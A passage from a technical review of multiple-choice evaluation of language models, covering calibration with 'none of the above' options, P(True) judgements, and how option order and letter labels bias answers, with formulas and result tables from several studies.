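Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). None was instruction-tuned. The questions came from BIG-Bench (a large collection of tasks), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA and two sets of reading and logic questions.

The 52B model was well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA. In almost all cases calibration improved with model size, and also when the prompt included five solved examples. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and makes the model write out its answer in full.

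Next, the researchers replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". With four options per question, this removed the right answer from about a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer from the rest. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply. Calibration for that option also became much worse, because even the 52B model gave it too little probability. Providing five or even twenty solved examples did not fix this.

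Models trained on human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer, had a different fault. Their letter probabilities were badly calibrated even with ordinary options. Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ of 2.5 before the softmax largely repaired this on three separate tests:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two options have logits 5 apart, the leading one normally gets a probability of 0.99. Dividing the logits by a temperature of $T = 2.5$ shrinks the gap to 2 and lowers the probability to 0.88. The division keeps the options in the same order, so the chosen answer doesn't change, and "none of the above" stays last if the model ranked it last. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature could not correct.

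### Why "none of the above" is a different kind of option

To choose among Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, a model only has to find the most plausible of the three. To choose "none of the above", it has to judge that each one is wrong. When a question has exactly one right answer, the ideal probability for the extra option is

$$P(\text{none}) = 1 - \sum_i P(y_i \text{ is right})$$

Suppose a question about Australia offers the options Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the above", and the model's information gives the three cities probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. "None of the above" should then get 0.90. Comparing the cities only with each other gives their relative shares, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which don't show how implausible all three are. The wording of "None of the above" doesn't show this either, because it is the same for every question.

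Some questions also become unclear when the right answer is removed. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the stage at which an unborn animal has the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus", but without it "an embryo" looks like a reasonable choice. Kadavath and colleagues thought the replacement made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions. Tam and colleagues were stricter, and on average judged 50% to 73% of the questions in a subject suitable, depending on the field. Part of the original drop in accuracy may therefore come from unsuitable questions.

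People also find "none of the above" hard. In an experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when that option was the right answer.

### Tests on newer models

Tam and colleagues selected the MMLU questions they judged suitable and tested 28 models on them. Even with this better selection, accuracy typically fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer, the models scored about as well as before. The drop was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer first and then detect that it is missing from the options.

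These figures are for the chosen answer, but Tam and colleagues also recorded GPT-4o-mini's letter probabilities. Its confidence in the option it chose fell by only 0.03 on average when the right answer was no longer among the options.

In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced a random option with "None of the above", except in questions where a second-best answer could pass as right. Eighteen open-weight models lost 12 points of accuracy on average. With four options, only about a quarter of the altered questions lose their right answer, so the loss on those questions could be far larger. Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.7 points, but a 7B Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 7.3. GPT-4o lost 3.9 points on a smaller group of tests when it reasoned step by step. The study measured only which answer each model chose, not its confidence. None of these tests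 includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the smaller losses after reasoning training suggest that those models may do better.

The most detailed measurements of confidence come from models that answer questions about medical images. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested twelve such models, shuffling the options to limit the effect of order. They tested adding "none" as an extra option separately from replacing the right answer with it, two cases that Kadavath and colleagues had mixed. The ECE figures below use the probability of the chosen letter.

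| Model | Accuracy, "none" added | ECE, "none" added | Accuracy, right answer replaced | ECE, right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | −6.5 points | +0.037 | −12.3 points | +0.120 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −6.8 points | +0.025 | −15.6 points | +0.121 |
| MedGemma-27B | −2.0 points | +0.017 | −27.6 points | +0.294 |
| Molmo-7B | −0.4 points | +0.034 | −32.3 points | +0.387 |

Adding the option did little harm. Replacing the right answer raised expected calibration error by about as much as it lowered accuracy, as happens when an overconfident model becomes less accurate but its confidence doesn't change. Fazla and colleagues confirmed that average uncertainty rarely rose, and that it fell with some models and methods.

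Confidence on the original question partly predicted which right answers would turn wrong after the options changed. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the letter probability separated these answers from those that stayed right with an AUROC of 0.80 when "none" was an extra option, but only 0.65 when "none" replaced the right answer.

Models that answer questions about videos have the same weakness. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that they gave "none of the above" a probability near zero even when every other option was wrong. Moving the option to each of the four positions did not solve the problem for Qwen3-VL-8B. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also ruled out the usual last position as the cause of the low hit rates for that option, though it measured only the chosen answer. Shuffling the options changed the results of 16 of its 20 models by less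 than two points.

Training can make a model choose "none of the above" more often, but it can also lower accuracy on questions where that option is wrong. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of good and bad answers to questions that included the option. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The average still improved, so the model had learned something beyond picking the option more often.

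### How a badly calibrated option can still give a warning

Ren and colleagues got a much better AUROC from PaLM-2 when they used the probability of "None of the above" as a warning sign. This may seem to clash with the finding that models give the option far too little probability, but calibration and ranking are separate, as an invented case shows:

| Candidates listed | Questions | Probability of "none" | How often "none" is right |
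|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer present | 750 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Right answer missing | 250 | 0.10 | 100% |

The model gives "none" an average probability of 0.04, although "none" is the correct answer to 25% of the questions. It never chooses "none", so it gets all 250 of those questions wrong. A system that abstains whenever the probability of "none" exceeds 0.05 would abstain on all 250. The probability is too low to be useful as an estimate, but it is higher on every question where "none" is correct than on any question where it isn't.

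*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave models a fifth option for abstaining and fitted a curve relating its use to the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. The study used the curve to calculate a threshold, the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. A model with a very low threshold will seldom abstain, but how often it abstains can still vary with its confidence. The prompt told the models that some questions might have no correct answer and to choose "5" if no answer was clearly correct. A different instruction could well change the threshold.

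Real models fall well short of the perfect ranking in the table. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, repeated the scores of Ren and colleagues with newer models on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. The models answered without seeing the original options, and the software listed up to four of their own answers as candidates. These are the AUROCs for the largest differences in accuracy, between GPT-4.1 and the small open-weight model Ministral-3-3B:

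| Score | GPT-4.1: TruthfulQA / MMLU / MedMCQA | Ministral-3-3B: TruthfulQA / MMLU / MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and Select | 0.510 / 0.516 / 0.554 | 0.563 / 0.545 / 0.549 |
| Sample and Select, "none" | 0.566 / 0.583 / 0.616 | 0.618 / 0.676 / 0.678 |
| Hybrid | 0.641 / 0.584 / 0.634 | 0.508 / 0.685 / 0.707 |
| Hybrid, "none" | 0.634 / 0.620 / 0.659 | 0.556 / 0.719 / 0.736 |
| P(True), single answer | 0.708 / 0.622 / 0.639 | 0.572 / 0.669 / 0.652 |

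The extra option raised AUROC in eleven of the twelve comparisons and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The hybrid rows test the option itself better, because both use the same yes/no judgement and only one subtracts the probability of "none". AUROC rose by 0.025 to 0.048 in those rows, except for one small loss. The gains for Sample and Select were larger, but that comparison also changes the scoring method, as the PaLM-2 comparison did.

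For Ministral, the best score on every dataset included a "none of the above" option. For GPT-4.1, the best score on every dataset needed no list of options. It was P(True) on TruthfulQA and MMLU, and length-normalised likelihood on MedMCQA (0.670). The comparison with P(True) is not exact, because P(True) applies to a single answer generated at temperature 0, while the other scores apply to an answer picked from several samples. Still, the results give little reason to use a list with "none of the above" for GPT-4.1 if the only goal is ranking.

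### Options that refer to other options

The meaning of "None of the above" also depends on the rest of the list. If it comes first, nothing is above it. Because Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) shuffled the options in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, they used "No other option is correct" instead. They replaced the right answer with this option in exactly one out of every $k$ questions, where $k$ is the number of options, so that a model that always picked it would score no better than chance.

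An "all of the above" option can give a true statement a low confidence score. Suppose a question asks which numbers are prime, with the options 2, 3, 5 and "all of the above". A good model should put nearly all its probability on the last option, so the letter probability for 2 will be close to zero, although 2 is prime. A system that treated this probability as confidence in the claim "2 is prime" would reject a true statement. Judging each candidate separately avoids this problem. Sampled answers to questions with one right answer rarely need such an option, but software that builds candidates from existing exams will encounter it. Tam and colleagues found that 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions included "none of the above" in their original form.

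### Rewording an option

Changing a few words can matter even when the meaning stays the same. Tam and colleagues tried four wordings of the escape option on questions where it was the right answer:

| Wording | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer not found" | 13.4% | 22.4% | 37.6% |
| "No valid options" | 21.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| "None of the options given is correct" | 25.6% | 35.8% | 49.4% |
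| "None of the above" | 32.3% | 31.7% | 47.6% |

Llama's accuracy more than doubled from the worst wording to the best, and the best wording differed between models. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports a similar jump for GPT-3.5 on 300 school maths problems. When there were five options and the last was always correct, accuracy was 16.7% if that option read "Something else" and 32.3% if it read "None of the above". With eleven options, the wording made almost no difference (11.3% against 12.0%).

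Both comparisons measured only which answer the model chose. But a wording change that doubles how often a model picks an option must also change that option's probability on many questions, so a threshold set for one wording of "none" may not work for another.

Both tests reworded only the escape option, so the effect of rewording ordinary options is harder to judge. A longer answer doesn't automatically get a lower letter probability, but the model still processes its text, and extra detail might make the answer seem more or less plausible. A direct test would lengthen one answer without changing its meaning, keep the question, the order and the other options fixed, and measure how much that answer's letter probability changes.

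Indirect evidence suggests that the text of the options contains clues to the correct answer. Raman and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Turner and Kurzeja, in which a decision tree (a simple chain of yes/no rules) scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without access to the questions. That result measures the chosen answer rather than confidence, and it applies to the dataset's own options. Options sampled from a model may not contain the same clues.

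### True/false judgements and P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues wanted a model to judge an answer without seeing the other options. They took the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer from each multiple-choice question and showed the model each one in a separate prompt with the question. The model replied A if it judged the answer true or B if it judged it false.

The 52B model was well calibrated here, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The model can reject every candidate by calling each one false, whereas "none of the above" required it to reject them all in a single step.

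P(True) applies the same prompt to answers the model wrote itself. The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words, school maths and short programs. Without solved examples, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but stayed close to 50%, so its calibration was poor. Solved examples improved calibration more than AUROC. The 52B model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

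A model's own answers were harder to judge than answers by people. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the judging. Showing the model five of its samples before it judged one of them helped more with short answers than with programs and long maths solutions. These confidence results all come from models without instruction tuning. Newer models' confidence scores can be far off, as Wang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 70B showed.

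The wording of the judgement can also matter. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* compared true/false items worded as questions with the same items worded as statements. GPT-4o's accuracy was 11.7 points higher with questions on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, but only 0.7 points higher on school maths. Those figures are for chosen answers, and the nearest comparison for confidence comes from Kapikiran and colleagues, who asked either whether an answer was correct or whether it was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe". With the plain question about correctness, AUROC was 0.049 to 0.065 higher for GPT-4.1 on all three datasets and slightly lower for Ministral. The two prompts were used on different sets of answers, so wording may explain only part of the difference.

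None of these tests turned the judgement round to ask whether an answer is wrong. The comparison would be simple to make. If $p_+$ is the probability of "true" for "the answer is correct" and $p_-$ the probability of "true" for "the answer is incorrect", then a consistent model should satisfy

$$p_+ + p_- = 1$$

A model that gives "true" a probability of 0.8 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation leans towards "true" whatever the claim. Its confidence in the original claim is 0.8 by the first wording and 0.6 (1 − 0.4) by the second. Kadavath and colleagues' prompt cannot reveal such a lean, because "True" always means that the proposed answer is correct. "True" is also always option A, so a preference for that letter would raise P(True) in the same way.

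### Nonsense questions and uniform labels

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, removed meaning from the questions and options to see what else a model might use to pick an answer. Their test, NonsenseQA, has 1,000 questions of 5 to 20 random words, each with four options of one to six random words. The correct option is chosen at random, so the expected score is 25%.

Thirteen open-weight models answered these questions after seeing five solved examples. When the correct answers were in random positions, all the models scored about 25%. When the researchers put the correct answer in the same position in both the examples and the test question, several models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. Some, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, referred to the examples in their reasoning. The high scores therefore show that models copy a pattern from the examples, not that they have a fixed bias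 toward one letter.

To weaken the pattern, Nowak and colleagues put the same dash in front of every option and asked for the answer's full text. They matched each reply to the closest option using a small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that can be compared. Eight of the thirteen models then averaged 25% on the nonsense questions, although Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above that. Asking for full text had a larger effect than changing the labels. Six models came close to chance when the options kept their letters and the models answered in full text, while several still scored high when the options had dashes and the models gave the usual short answer.

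On five real benchmarks, the researchers measured how much accuracy varied as the right answer moved, and divided the variance under the new method by the variance under the usual one:

$$\sigma_R^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dashes, full text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{letters}}}$$

The geometric mean of the ratios was 0.33, a threefold reduction, and computing time rose by about 3% in the one case timed. The ratio ranged from 0.11 on CommonsenseQA to 0.99, practically no benefit, on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. On four of the benchmarks, the solved examples moved along with the test answers, which is an unusually harsh condition. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, is probably a better guide to ordinary use because its examples stayed fixed. The ratio there was 0.49, with lower variance in nine of the thirteen models.

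The choice of symbol also had some effect. On CommonsenseQA, using the same symbol for every option gave steadier accuracy than using a different symbol for each. Nowak and colleagues suspect that "X" is a poor choice because people often use it to mark wrong answers.

Nowak and colleagues report results only for the chosen answer, and their method provides no letter probability. When every option starts with a dash, no single token identifies the model's choice. A developer who wants a confidence score would have to use the probability of the option's full text, which again depends on its length and wording, or ask the model several times and count how often the answers agree.

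## How option order and letters change the answer

Selection bias is a model's tendency to choose certain letters or positions in a list regardless of what the options say. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) counted how often models chose each letter on 1,000 MMLU questions. Each of the four letters was the right answer to 250 questions, so an unbiased model should choose each about a quarter of the time. LLaMA-30B, an open-weight model, chose A for 34.6% of the questions and D for only 15.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, chose C most often (32.3%) and D least often (19.6%).

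The letter a model was biased toward varied across the 20 models in the study, even between models of different sizes trained on the same data. Within one model, the bias was fairly similar across subjects, but solved examples in the prompt could change it. LLaMA-30B was biased against C without examples and toward it with five.

### How a letter preference can reverse an answer

Suppose a model has to choose between two options. It believes X is right with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, but it also prefers the letter A to the letter B by 0.7 to 0.3. Zheng and colleagues assume that the two influences multiply. Dividing each product by the sum of the products then makes the probabilities add up to 1:

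$$P(\text{letter } i) = \frac{\text{preference for } i \times \text{belief in the option at } i}{\sum_j \text{preference for } j \times \text{belief in the option at } j}$$

| Order | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X at A, Y at B | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.54 = 0.78 |
| Y at A, X at B | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.46 = 0.39 |

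The model answers X in one order and Y in the other, although its beliefs are the same in both. The order changes the answer because the letter preference (7 to 3) is stronger than the belief (6 to 4). If the model's belief in X were 0.95, the same letter preference would give X a probability of 0.98 in one order and 0.89 in the other, so the model would answer X in both.

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, which type of energy a radiator gives off. They rotated the options "heat", "light", "solar" and "electrical" through the four letters. The model answered A every time, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. In the other three orders, "heat" had a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while the wrong option at A had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Each wrong option had almost no probability when it was at any other letter.

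The multiplication formula relies on the simplifying assumption that reordering the options changes neither the model's letter preference nor its belief in each option. Zheng and colleagues built their correction method, PriDe, on that assumption.

### Flip rate, position gap and RStd

The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model chooses a different option when the options are reordered. Measuring it doesn't require an answer key, but the result depends on how many orders the tester tries. When Ok and colleagues tested some of their models on all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the four rotations alone.

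The position gap is a model's accuracy with the right answer in its best position minus its accuracy with the right answer in its worst. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU with every right answer moved to A, then to B, C and D:

| Right answer always at | A | B | C | D | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 27.0 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 13.3 points |

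In the original order, LLaMA-30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5-turbo. With every right answer at A, it came out ahead.

The recall standard deviation (RStd) uses the results for all the letters instead of only the best and worst. The recall $R_k$ is the share of questions with the right answer at letter $k$ that the model gets right. With $K$ letters and an average recall of $\bar{R}$,

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (R_k - \bar{R})^2}$$

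GPT-3.5-turbo's four figures in the table have an RStd of 4.8 points.

RStd and the position gap both compare averages over many questions, so opposite leanings on different questions can cancel out. Here is a test with only two questions, each with two options:

| | Right answer at A | Right answer at B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: the model always answers A | right | wrong |
| Question 2: the model always answers B | wrong | right |
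| Recall | 50% | 50% |

The chosen option changes on both questions, so the flip rate is 100%. The two recalls are equal, so RStd and the position gap are both zero. If the model always answered A to question 2 as well, the flip rate would still be 100%, but RStd would be 50 points and the position gap would be 100 points.

*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) states that a model whose answers never depend on option order cannot have an overall preference for a position, but a model without an overall preference may still give answers that depend on order. A low RStd therefore gives little assurance that option order didn't affect the confidence score on a single answer.

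### Does the model follow the letter or the place?

Selection bias may include both token bias, a preference for the letter itself, and position bias, a preference for a place in the list, such as the first line. The two are hard to distinguish in an ordinary list because A always comes first.

*A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and Han, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that compares two answers and picks the better one, which comes first and is labelled A. If the labels swap places and the answers stay where they are, the better answer becomes B, and a model that still picks A is choosing by letter. If the answers swap places and the labels stay where they are, a model that still picks A could be choosing by letter or by position. The survey calls this second result position bias, but neither this test nor one that rotates the options under fixed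 letters can separate the two effects.

Zheng and colleagues therefore ran two further tests:

1. **Shuffling the letters.** The list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom, with a new order for each question. Any letter can then stand in any place, so a preference for the first line no longer favours one letter. An RStd calculated by letter should reflect only token bias.
2. **Removing the letters.** The model sees the options without labels and has to choose one by its text. Any remaining unevenness should come from position bias.

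The results for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, now of historical interest, were:

| Format | RStd | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Shuffling the letters barely reduced the unevenness, while removing them eliminated most of it. Both results suggest that the letters are the main cause. Other labels didn't solve the problem. RStd was 3.8 with the numbers 1 to 4 and 8.1 with letters in brackets. When the prompt told the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly, RStd was 6.1, slightly worse than without that instruction.

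Removing the letters reduced the bias in most other models, but it remained pronounced in LLaMA-30B, Vicuna-33B and Falcon-40B. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, RStd on MMLU rose slightly without letters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that token bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out in those two models.

Removing the letters also changes how the model answers. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option. For the open-weight models, the researchers picked the option with the highest length-normalised likelihood, which is an imperfect score. Using nonsense questions, Nowak and colleagues found that asking for an answer's full text can have a larger effect than changing the labels. Some of the fall from 5.5 to 1.0 may therefore come from the new way of answering.

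A month before Zheng and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, attributed order effects to the options' positions. They proposed that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is both uncertain between its top two or three choices and biased towards certain positions.

They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. Because they knew the right answers, they could look for the most and least helpful orders. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on logical deduction puzzles ranged from 84.2% to 97.3%. That gap of 13.1 points was the smallest they found in this setting. InstructGPT's accuracy on the same puzzles ranged from 24.6% to 98.7%. These are gaps between the most and least helpful orders, so they are much larger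 than the effect of an ordinary shuffle.

Placing the model's top two options first and last tended to increase the effect, and placing them next to each other tended to reduce it. But moving an option also changed its letter, so the experiment cannot show that position was the cause. Zheng and colleagues made the same objection and added that the study covered only two models.

Evidence from 2023 suggests that the letters were the main cause of the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo, and that the relative size of the letter and position effects varied in other models. Developers can correct the combined effect without separating the two, as long as the letters stay in their usual order. If they want to fix the bias by changing or removing the letters, they need to know how much of it comes from an option's position.

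### Separating how often answers change from where they go

Many studies measure selection bias by counting how often a model chooses each letter. Ok and colleagues showed that this count combines two quantities. They tested 41 open-weight checkpoints (released versions of models) on 12 benchmarks and asked every question once for each rotation of the answer options.

If a model sticks to the same option throughout, its answers land once on each letter, because the option visits each letter once. Only questions with changing answers can make the letter counts uneven. Let $F$ be the flip rate, $f$ the share of all answers at each letter, and $g$ the same share among only the questions that flip. With $K$ options,

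$$f = (1 - F) \cdot \frac{1}{K} + F \cdot g$$

Subtracting the even share $1/K$ from both sides gives $f - 1/K = F\,(g - 1/K)$, so the standard deviations (SD) across the letters obey

$$\text{SD}(f) = F \times \text{SD}(g)$$

The unevenness of the letter counts is thus the flip rate times the positional skew, which measures how strongly the changing answers favour certain letters. Two invented models show how the same counts can arise in different ways:

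| | Flip rate | Letters chosen on flipping questions (A/B/C/D) | Letters chosen overall (A/B/C/D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 40 / 20 / 20 / 20% | 31 / 23 / 23 / 23% |
| Model 2 | 10% | 85 / 5 / 5 / 5% | 31 / 23 / 23 / 23% |

Order affects four times as many questions in model 1, but the overall letter counts are identical. Ok and colleagues found a real pair like this. Qwen2.5-72B on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had nearly the same unevenness but opposite combinations of the two quantities.

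When each question is tested with its right answer at every letter, RStd can be split in a similar way. It equals the flip rate times the unevenness across letters in the model's accuracy on the questions that flip. In the earlier two-question test, the flip rate was 1 and the unevenness was 0, so RStd was 0.

The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, whereas the skew had a correlation of only −0.33 with accuracy. The skew instead reflected the model's letter preference, which Ok and colleagues estimated from a separate 5% of the questions. On four-option benchmarks, the changing answers leaned towards the same letters as the estimated preference, with a typical similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the same direction.

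Comparing models by letter counts alone can mislead. Ok and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further, such as by instruction tuning. Among the comparisons where the unevenness of the letter counts and the flip rate both showed statistically clear changes, the two moved in opposite directions about one time in six.

### Order matters most when the model is unsure

The multiplication formula predicts that a letter preference will change the answer only when the decision is close. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found some indirect evidence for this. They asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions where order affected the answer. That result is hard to interpret without the same figure for the other questions.

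Letter probabilities allow a better test. Ok and colleagues used the probability gap between the two most likely letters in the original order to predict which questions would get a different answer when the options were reordered. The median AUROC was 0.85. When they excluded the original answer from the count of changed answers, so that it wasn't used in both the predictor and the outcome, the AUROC was still 0.82 on benchmarks with at least three options.

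The gap was better at separating questions whose answers changed with option order from stable right answers (0.88) than from stable wrong ones (0.70). A model can be confidently wrong in every order, and then neither its letter probabilities nor a reordering test will reveal the mistake.

*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, Logesh L and Misri, 2026) found the same pattern in two small models. The researchers gave each model 1,200 questions with the options in eight different orders, then compared the answers for each pair of orders. Qwen3-1.7B's answers differed in 70% of pairs when the gap between the top two options was smallest, and in 2% when it was largest. Some of this difference comes from the method, because the same orders were used to determine both the answers and the gap.

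Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied the uncertainty directly. They took 7,609 Italian reading questions and offered two answers in both orders. In the easiest version, the model saw the passage that contained the right answer. Next, they removed the passage. In the last version, they also replaced both answers with irrelevant ones and arbitrarily labelled one of them correct. Each cell below gives accuracy with the "correct" answer first, then second:

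| Model | With passage | Without passage | Two irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 / 84.6% | 66.2 / 28.8% | 64.8 / 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8 / 90.7% | 69.5 / 66.2% | 41.1 / 59.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0 / 90.9% | 76.5 / 61.2% | 61.6 / 26.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0 / 91.3% | 69.3 / 76.2% | 25.6 / 52.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.3 / 91.2% | 63.7 / 76.1% | 70.5 / 28.8% |

With the passage, order made a difference of about two points or less for every model except Llama. Without it, the differences ranged from 3 to 37 points, and with irrelevant answers they ranged from 18 to 54. Llama's figures overstate the effect somewhat, because it gave no valid reply to 27% of the questions when the passage was missing and the wrong answer came first. The effect grew with uncertainty, but three levels of uncertainty are too few to show that the growth was exponential, as Labruna and colleagues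 describe it.

The position a model preferred also changed with the task. Phi-4 leaned towards the second answer when it was not given the passage, and towards the first when both answers were irrelevant. In a separate test with 807 pairs of arguments from Reddit, all five models did better when the more persuasive argument came second. Gemma 3 chose correctly 82.3% of the time in that order and 30.2% when the more persuasive argument came first. A single fixed preference for each model, as in the X and Y example, would not describe these results.

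Option order may matter more when the options are a model's own sampled answers. Exam questions often include options that are easy to rule out, while a model tends to produce several different answers when it is unsure. If order does matter more for these lists, flip rates from exam benchmarks would understate how often reordering changes the answer on open questions.

### The size of the effect in recent models

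Early tests on MMLU found sizeable effects in open-weight models. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, counted a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one. Among the instruction-tuned versions, Llama 3 70B's score fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Falcon 40B's from 54.7% to 39.8%. This rule can never raise a score, so the fall measures instability and doesn't show that the shuffled questions were harder. Some may have been harder, because over 95% of MMLU's original questions listed their options in a logical order, such as rising numbers, and shuffling broke it.

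Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, provide more current figures. They moved the right answer to each of the four positions on the full MMLU test, with the letters in their usual order. Their "position bias" is therefore selection bias as a whole. The table gives the position gap in percentage points for seven of the eight models:

| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
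|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less bias. The smallest model had the largest gap, but among the others the gap did not shrink steadily with size. With direct answers and no examples, Qwen3-235B had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had a larger gap than DeepSeek-V3.2.

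Solved examples in the prompt can make the effect of option order much larger. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. Some letters may be correct more often than others in the examples, and a model can copy that pattern, as several models did on Nowak and colleagues' nonsense questions.

When the prompt contained no examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models, made no difference to GPT-5.2, and slightly widened the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2. Models with built-in extended reasoning had even smaller gaps, and Li and colleagues call them nearly immune. But letter probabilities used as confidence scores are usually read without any reasoning first, so the direct-answer columns are closer to that use.

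A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic, while DeepSeek-V4's stayed between 1.5 and 3.4 in all five languages tested. The other languages had 1,425 questions each, about a tenth as many as English, which makes small differences less certain but can't explain gaps of 20 points or more.

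Compressing a model can also change which letter it picks most often. Khan and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits, which saves memory. The original model picked D most often, 40% of the time, while the compressed one picked A 78% of the time. The larger Qwen3-1.7B changed less, with its most common answer going from A (29%) to B (37%). Developers would need to measure this in the exact version they plan to run.

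The newest models with published results are three from OpenAI, which Ok and colleagues tested on 535 MMLU questions from five subjects. Each model replied with one letter. These models can give different replies to the same prompt, so the researchers also asked every question twice in the same order:

| Model | Answer changed, same order asked again | Answer changed, different order | Flip rate over four orders |
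|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, reordering the options changed the answer about as often as asking the same question again. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a statistically clear extra effect, with reordering changing its answer about four percentage points more often than repetition. Luna's flip rate after reordering was 34.2%, but the repeat test suggests that most of this could be ordinary randomness. A conservative statistical test found no letter preference in any of the three models.

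### Easy benchmarks can hide the bias

A model that gets nearly every question right has little room for its answers to change. Ok and colleagues give the exact limit. Every question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer among its $K$ rotations, so with average accuracy $A$, the flip rate satisfies

$$F \le K(1 - A)$$

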